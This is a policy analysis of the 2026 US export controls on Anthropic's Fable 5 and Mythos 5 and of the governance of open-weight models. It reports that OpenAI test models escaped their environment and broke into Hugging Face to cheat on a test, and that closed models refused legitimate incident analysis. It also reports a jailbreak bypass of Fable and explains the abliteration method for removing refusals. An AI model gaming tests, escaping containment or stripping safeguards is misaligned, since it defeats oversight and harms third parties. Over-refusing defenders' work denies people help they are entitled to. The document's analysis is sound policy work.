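Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld of Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government before the launch and received its approval.

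Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the findings.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* notes that the letter would stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it.

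Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

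Lutnick eased the order two weeks later. His letter of June 26 allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate. The letter left the ban on Fable in place. Although Fable is the version with more safeguards, it would have been open to anyone with an account, while Mythos was going to a short list of known organisations.

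On June 30 the department withdrew the remaining controls, and access to Fable returned the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Listed US organisations |
| From July 1 | The general public, worldwide | The listed organisations, with talks about adding others |

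The evidence that Fable posed a special danger looks thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the one exploit could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had taken its side in an open letter within two days of the order. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate in its letter. The government may have had other evidence that it did not disclose.

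The government did get something from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, but the company had a weak negotiating position while its best models were offline.

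Foreign customers had a new reason to worry about depending on American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the loss of trust will be hard to repair. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the timing shows that it saw a marketing opportunity, not that the order produced a rival. They also note that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US labs were born abroad. Many of these people will have become citizens or permanent residents and wouldn't have needed a licence, but a lasting order could still have kept a lot of Anthropic's engineers from working on its main product.

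### Commerce's two legal grounds

The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and a section of the regulations, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b).

Section 4817 requires the department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It permits interim controls and refers to informing a person that they need a licence, so using a letter was not improper in itself. But the section covers technologies that the government has identified through a process that involves several agencies and public comment, and no such process appears to have identified Fable or Mythos, which had been on the market for three days. The Act exempts BIS from the usual procedure for making regulations, so it can issue many of its rules without advance notice. That general exemption doesn't obviously cancel the public comment requirement that Congress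 wrote into this section, however.

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave this risk some factual basis. A spy agency could use a tool that finds unknown software flaws. It could also sign up through a company in a friendly country, which supports covering more places than China and Russia.

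That argument doesn't extend to all foreigners, because the section covers particular users in particular countries. Mayer Brown calls its use for a worldwide requirement unprecedented. The letter covered both a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office and an anonymous customer in Moscow, and the department didn't explain in it which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

Section 744.6 of the regulations would have fitted the stated concern better. It restricts what Americans may do to support foreign military-intelligence agencies, and "support" includes performing a service, so BIS wouldn't have to show that any item had left the country. BIS can give notice by letter under this section too. But an order under this section would have covered only services that might help those agencies, not services to all foreigners, and Anthropic could have tried to comply by screening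 customers.

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds assume that there was an export or transfer to license. That assumption is the weakest part of the department's position, at least for ordinary customers.

If a customer in London sends Fable a prompt and a computer in Virginia runs the model, the text it sends back leaves the United States but the model doesn't. The letter required a licence for the model. If the customer is instead a Canadian student in Boston, nothing leaves the country, and the department has to show that Anthropic "released" technology or source code to the student.

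BIS has generally interpreted "release" narrowly. The *Harvard Law Review* essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable sees neither its weights nor its architecture. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The industry had relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

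The department's best reply is probably that distillation can give a foreign developer a similar model without the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. A skilled engineer can, with effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly leaves out object code. If handing over object code isn't a release, answering a prompt shouldn't become one just because distillation is possible. If anything, the comparison favours the government, because distilling Fable produces a different set of weights. Distillation on a useful scale also takes a huge number of exchanges, and the letter applied to a customer's first question.

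The analysis changes when a developer hands over weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes the weights as the actual item of technology, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay agrees that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release. BIS had also classified weights as technology in the Diffusion Rule, which would have helped the department in June. Still, one could argue that weights resemble object code, since a machine runs them and people can't read them. In that case, showing them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would not be a deemed export. Sending weights abroad is an export whether they are technology or software.

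| Situation | Under BIS's earlier approach | Under the June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a data centre in Germany | An export | Licence needed |
| A Canadian engineer in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Probably a deemed export to Canada | Licence needed |
| A customer in London uses the model through an API | Not an export | Licence needed |
| A Canadian student in Boston does the same | Not a deemed export | Licence needed |
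| An American in Boston does the same | Not an export | No licence needed, but no access either, because Anthropic couldn't tell who was American |

Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible and has also suggested applying the rules to the model's answers instead of the model. An answer can itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something on the control list, and the user certainly receives it. BIS already controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exclusion for people who report vulnerabilities so that others can fix them. A detailed answer that helped a foreign user build a hacking tool might therefore need a licence. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the letter named the models, not their answers, and didn't say which controlled items the answers might help to build. The theory would better justify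 a narrower order telling Anthropic to block certain answers to foreign users, since ordinary answers, such as recipes, are not controlled technology.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This seems wrong for the weights, since nobody outside the company and its hosts could download them. But the department's own theory strengthens the argument. If using Fable amounts to receiving it, then Anthropic had made it available to the whole public on June 9, before the letter arrived. The government would answer that Anthropic's terms limit what customers may do, and that published material must be free of restrictions on passing it on.

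Sanctions law might also restrict who can use a model, since the Treasury Department already uses it to bar Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

A court might still have sided with the government. Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about threats from foreign intelligence services, and they sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations. But they are less willing to accept a new reading that surprises people, and this one contradicted opinions on the agency's website. The department would probably have won on access to the weights and lost on ordinary use of the model.

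### Questions in Congress and an abandoned lawsuit

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 and requested answers by June 26. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their letter. The members asked whether the department had followed the process that section 4817 requires and what evidence it had of military-intelligence use. They asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same ability, and whether the government had tested them by the same standard. They also asked who could restore access to Fable and by what criteria, and whether other developers would get similar letters.

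At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help to review licence applications, but is-informed letters don't necessarily follow the same process. That is a reasonable account of how BIS normally uses such letters, but it doesn't settle whether section 4817 requires more when the Commerce Department relies on that section to control a new technology.

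Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said that was CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of Fable's safeguards.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. The voluntary framework therefore relies partly on the threat of another letter. His answer also suggests that the bureau stands by its reading of the law even though it withdrew its order.

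The only known court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). The export statute partly forced this choice of argument, because it bars the usual claim that a federal agency's decision was arbitrary. A plaintiff generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

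Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, but its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption. Courts can sometimes hear a dispute that has ended, if it was too short to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same party, but only if a plaintiff wants to continue. Anthropic had the most at stake and chose to negotiate. Other developers may well do the same, because a few weeks offline can cost more than a legal victory would be worth, so a court may never decide the question.

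The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would expressly authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items under its control. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is fair but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The firm also suggests that BIS could set public technical criteria by putting certain models in its holding category for new technologies. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

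### Remote access to chips, and China's draft limits

In November 2026, BIS issued a general rule on remote access to chips, but not to models. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. For example, a Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's best chips could previously rent them in a Malaysian data centre.

Morrison Foerster explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions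 of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

or about 760 such chips, which is small next to the tens of thousands that developers use to train frontier models. Data centres that share work over a network may have to add their totals together.

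The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold. The regulations have long treated a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer that may need a licence, even if the item doesn't move. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

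BIS's approach here differs from the one in the Fable letter. BIS attached the licence to the chips, which are physical goods that somebody sent abroad, without saying that renting out computing power is an export. It also published the threshold and invited comments. It can't regulate a closed model this way if the weights stay in the United States, because there is no item abroad whose use could change. The same method might work if the developer hosts a copy of the weights abroad.

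Since the November rule also abolished 4E091, the control list no longer has an entry written for model weights. Closed weights are still subject to the regulations, but unless another entry covers them, a developer can presumably send them to most countries without a licence. To stop such an export, BIS would have to use its general restrictions on dangerous recipients and uses, or write another letter. The administration has claimed the power to stop foreigners from using Fable, but it has dropped the only general rule against sending a frontier model's weights abroad. This gap may not matter much in practice, because developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, but it would matter if a developer sold a copy to a foreign customer with poor security.

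China moved in the other direction in October 2026, with draft limits on exporting the weights of frontier models. It had already applied export law to software in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies and so gained a say over any sale of TikTok. The effect of the new limits would depend largely on whether posting weights online counts as an export. If it does, a Chinese developer would need the Chinese government's permission for a release like Kimi K3, and Americans could lose access to future Chinese models without any action by the US government.

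## Should developers be free to publish the weights of frontier models?

US law doesn't generally stop a developer from publishing a frontier model's weights, and the export regulations no longer apply once the weights are public. The Biden and Trump administrations both considered restricting open-weight models and decided against it, at least for American ones. The decision has since become harder because the best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and most of them are Chinese.

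### The 2024 plan

In July 2024, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, finished its study of open weights under Executive Order 14110. Its chapter *Policy Approaches* compared three options. The government could restrict publication through bans, licences or staged release; monitor models and build up the staff and knowledge to respond to dangerous ones; or leave open models alone, and perhaps subsidise them.

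NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed monitoring the risks of open models, because the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. They would collect evidence and act only when a model crossed a threshold. For cyberattacks, an indicator might be how much of a simulated company network an open model can take over without help.

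NTIA's plan depended on marginal risk, which is the extra risk from publishing a model's weights compared with what people can already do using closed models, search engines and other tools. If a criminal gang has a 30% chance of breaking into a company with the tools it has, and a 32% chance with a newly published model, the marginal risk is two percentage points. NTIA wanted the government to consider intervening only when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits.

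Judging an open model by the risk it adds keeps officials from blaming it for something anyone could already do. But this method works badly when models improve in small steps. If ten releases in a row each add two percentage points to a gang's chance of success, that chance rises from 30% to 50%, although no single release looked serious. Officials can guard against this by setting thresholds in advance, provided the thresholds are based on what a model can do and not just on how much it adds to the last one.

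NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials can use closed models to anticipate what open ones will soon be able to do. Restrictions work best before any open model has the ability, because nobody can remove the model's weights from circulation once they are published.

After President Trump revoked the order behind the study, his AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured active support for open models. It said they had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, and it let developers decide whether to publish. It also proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to obtain computing power. The plan assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models, including Chinese ones, so the evidence-gathering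 part of NTIA's plan survived in another form. NTIA's thresholds were not carried over, and no agency appears to have published a capability level at which the government would restrict open weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far open models trail closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The easiest 18 tasks needed little security experience, and the hardest eight needed ten years or more. AISI then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results.

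| Open model | Closed match on short tasks | Time between releases | Cost of a long attack run, open and closed | Cost per solved task, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

The costs use the developers' advertised prices, and the last column counts only tasks that both models solved every time.

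The long runs took place on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. From the two kinds of test, UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. It trusted the long runs less because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

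Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the older closed models but not with the newest ones. Moonshot offered K3 as a service before publishing the weights, so UK AISI and CAISI could test it first. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on July 23, four days before the weights. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, though the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards.

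On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The average is less informative than it looks, because an attacker who owns a copy can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

or 90%. Ten attempts can't pin down the rate, however. It could plausibly be well under 1% or above 40%. And on a real network, 21 failures might well alert someone.

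The gap also depends on the subject and the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so private tests are probably the better guide, and they make the open model look further behind.

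Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months, an equally capable one would appear between August and November. UK AISI declined to make that prediction, and K3 had not reached that level in July. But a few months would give hospitals and utilities very little time to repair their systems, and Congress usually takes longer than that to pass a law.

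### How easily safeguards come off

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyberattack requests that CAISI gave it, and public jailbreaks did little to change that. When CAISI ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused, presumably because building an exploit for a known flaw is also ordinary security work. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US ones. K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test.

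These results are a lower limit on what a determined user can get, since CAISI didn't test copies whose safeguards someone had removed from the weights. One way to do that is "abliteration". A researcher records the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, while it reads requests it would refuse and requests it would answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, that is closely tied to refusing. If r has length one, the researcher changes each relevant matrix of weights, W, to

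W′ = W − r rᵀ W

so that the model can no longer write anything along that direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this removed most refusals from 13 open models, with little damage to their other abilities. The same year, Dmitrii Volkov used related methods to strip the safeguards from Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version in 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A model the size of K3 needs far more hardware, but one person can do the work and give everyone else the result.

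Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with about seven billion weights. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering had little effect on their other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to break into software is also needed to write and repair it.

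### What open models are used for

The clearest benefit of open weights is lower prices. Any company with suitable servers can sell access to an open model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. By late 2025, open models handled about a third of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Chinese open models averaged 13% over the preceding year and came close to 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter published those figures with Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies. The figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate open models' share of the whole market. They also exclude anyone who runs a model privately.

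A user who has the weights also keeps control of the data and the model version. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that a company can stay on one version, adapt it, and run it offline. It is easy to see the value of that independence after what happened to Fable 5's customers in June 2026.

The clearest example of an open model helping with security comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards off when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, to cheat on the test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending them real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own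 machines, so none of its sensitive data left the company. It went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

GLM-5.2 was useful to defenders partly because it didn't refuse their requests, and attackers would want it for the same reason. A closed developer could offer defenders the same help by approving them in advance, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and small firms may never get it.

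The evidence in the public debate is thinner for biological and chemical weapons. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on laboratory skill, and can get much of the same text from a closed model. This is a good reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not weights are open. The argument is less reassuring about models that can coach someone through laboratory problems, because such coaching partly replaces hands-on skill. Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, so the cyber results are more worrying.

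### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to restrict Chinese open models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese developers to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would publish an advisory that discouraged companies from using Chinese models.
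- An executive order would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over technology supply chains to restrict Chinese open models.

Officials who feared slowing innovation blocked all four, and some of those officials had left by July 2026. The administration also had diplomatic reasons for caution. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June, but the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

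The release of Moonshot's K3 on July 16 revived the argument over open weights. On July 19, the venture investor David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source told Axios that every three to five months, the labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. On July 22, officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table".

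Two days later, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter doesn't mention China. The companies argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models needs a targeted response.

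The weakest part of the letter is its comparison with open-source software, which it says can be more secure because many people examine it. A programmer who finds a flaw in open code can usually see the cause, write a correction and send it to everyone. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. Releasing a corrected model also doesn't remove the old one from an attacker's computer, and the attacker may prefer the flawed version. Outside research on open weights does help developers make later models safer.

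The letter had 25 signatories on Friday, July 24, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. OpenAI and Google signed the next day. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories by Tuesday, not including Anthropic or Amazon. By August, Amazon had signed and the total had passed 230, but Anthropic appears never to have signed.

| Company | Response to the letter | Commercial interest |
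|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted it from the first day | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so more developers and hosts mean more customers |
| Microsoft | Signed early | Rents computers for running open models, but also owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Meta | Signed early | Publishes some models, and gains if rivals can't charge much for theirs |
| Google | Signed a day late | Sells closed Gemini models, publishes smaller open ones, and rents computers for both |
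| OpenAI | Signed a day late | Earns its money from closed models, though it has published open ones |
| Amazon | Signed by August | Rents computers for open models, but owns a large stake in Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells access to closed models only, so cheap open ones compete with its whole business |

Moonshot also has an interest in openness. Publishing K3's weights won it users who might not have trusted a Chinese service, and the model's licence requires large hosts to agree terms with the company.

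Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the critics on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had never called for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

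Critics had accused Anthropic of supporting a ban. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on dri.es by a supporter of open weights, argues that the real disagreement is over when the risks justify restricting a release, and whether restrictions would mostly concentrate power in the largest labs. Amodei's denial seems to describe his proposal fairly, but the same test would affect open and closed models very differently. A closed model can pass because its developer watches for misuse and blocks dangerous requests, whereas a sensible test of an open model has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. A model as good at hacking as Fable 5 might therefore pass if Anthropic sold access to it and fail if anyone published its weights. For the most capable models, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open release, and Anthropic would gain from that whatever its motives.

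### The August exemption and what followed

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the administration's August framework for reviewing new models exempts open models made by US companies. Axios reports that the unpublished text also says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. But Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, says that an open model could face review later if its abilities jumped.

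This gives developers a reason to publish weights instead of selling access. A developer whose model is very good at hacking is supposed to show it to the government before selling access, but not before publishing the weights, even though published weights, unlike access, can't be withdrawn. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any reason for supervising closed models applies to open ones too. Few developers would give away their most valuable model to avoid a voluntary test, so the exemption matters more for companies such as Nvidia that profit from publishing.

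Others objected that the exemption helped China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was unlikely to join a voluntary scheme for US companies with or without the exemption.

Since then, the government has restricted its own use of Chinese models but not private use. On October 19, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order that tells 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, including other companies' applications built on them (*Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026)). The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from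 China*. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that DeepSeek will be hard to track inside third-party products.

The stated reason for the order is that federal data could reach China. That is a sound objection to DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' prompts to the company, but a weaker one to running a copy of the weights on an American server, since a file of weights can't send data by itself. The model could still contain planted behaviour, such as writing insecure code for certain users, and testers might well miss it.

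In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). As of December 5, no federal ban on Chinese or American open weights appears to be in force outside government systems.

### Five ways to govern publication

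Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies soon spread to people whom US officials can't reach. This is a practical problem for any rule on publication, but the options differ in whom they can still reach.

| Option | Who has to comply | What US officials can do once copies are abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Nobody | Prosecute people who misuse a model, if they can find and arrest them |
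| Pre-release testing | Developers in the United States, before publication | Nothing about the copies; they can only warn likely targets |
| Safe harbour for tested models | Developers that want the legal protection | Withdraw the protection from the developer |
| Limits by origin | US agencies, hosts and businesses | Keep the model off US servers, with no effect elsewhere |
| Ban on open frontier models | Developers, hosts and perhaps users in the United States | Remove copies from US hosts and ask other governments to do the same |

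Most of the letter's signatories support leaving publication unrestricted. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner makes the case most directly, arguing that if the United States restricts its own open models, countries that want to run AI themselves will build on Chinese ones, and Americans will lose influence without removing any danger. This argument is persuasive as long as Chinese open models are at least as capable as American ones. It fails for an American model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already available, because publishing it would give attackers something they couldn't get from China. Criminal law is a poor substitute for caution in that case, since many attackers work from countries that won't extradite them.

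Pre-release testing is aimed at that case, since refusing a release only works before the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered version, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. Developers can test a model with its safeguards removed, which answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if someone can remove them in minutes. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and released the original model after finding that the fine-tuned version still fell short of the company's own danger level.

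A harder objection is that a US rule wouldn't bind the developers that publish the most capable open models. Officials could test Chinese models, as CAISI did, but couldn't stop their release. Compulsory tests would also cost a university or start-up proportionally more than they would cost Anthropic, which already runs many of its own. Officials could spare nearly all American releases this cost by testing only models that seemed likely to exceed the best open model by a wide margin. They would also need a fixed upper limit, because a series of small improvements could otherwise go untested.

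A safe harbour would offer developers legal protection as an incentive. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes one under antitrust law. The leading labs want to cooperate against theft and distillation without being accused of collusion. The law would let them do so if they published capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now irregular. Of the five options, only this one would directly produce more good American open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants safer American models to be a national priority.

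The trade would let the few dominant frontier companies coordinate, which antitrust law exists to prevent, and a promised release date would put pressure on evaluators to approve the models. The labs would presumably publish older models, so Chinese models might still be better. Congress could instead protect developers of tested models from lawsuits over later misuse. That would suit small developers, but if a new technique made a tested model dangerous two years later, victims could sue only the attacker.

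Limits based on a model's country of origin address a different worry, dependence on a rival state. A government may reasonably refuse to run its tax system on a model whose developer must obey Beijing. On the trade argument for such limits, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes restrictions, accepts that trade law calls it dumping to sell below cost with state backing in order to damage a foreign industry. But the usual remedy is a duty on the import price, and a free download has no price to tax and doesn't pass through a port.

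Existing legal tools are also poorly suited to restricting published weights. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off US access to a developer's models, but it would do so mostly by making corporate lawyers cautious. Treasury sanctions or the supply-chain rules would go further. The Commerce Department used those rules in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. That ban could take away Kaspersky's customers and block its updates, but a downloaded copy of K3 keeps working without Moonshot.

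Large hosts would be the easiest place to enforce such limits. Khawam (2026) argues similarly in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export rules can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. A rule for cloud companies would end most US use of a model as large as K3, but it would do much less about a Chinese model that someone has fine-tuned and renamed. It would hardly hinder foreign attackers, who could rent computers elsewhere, while American defenders would lose the tool that Hugging Face used.

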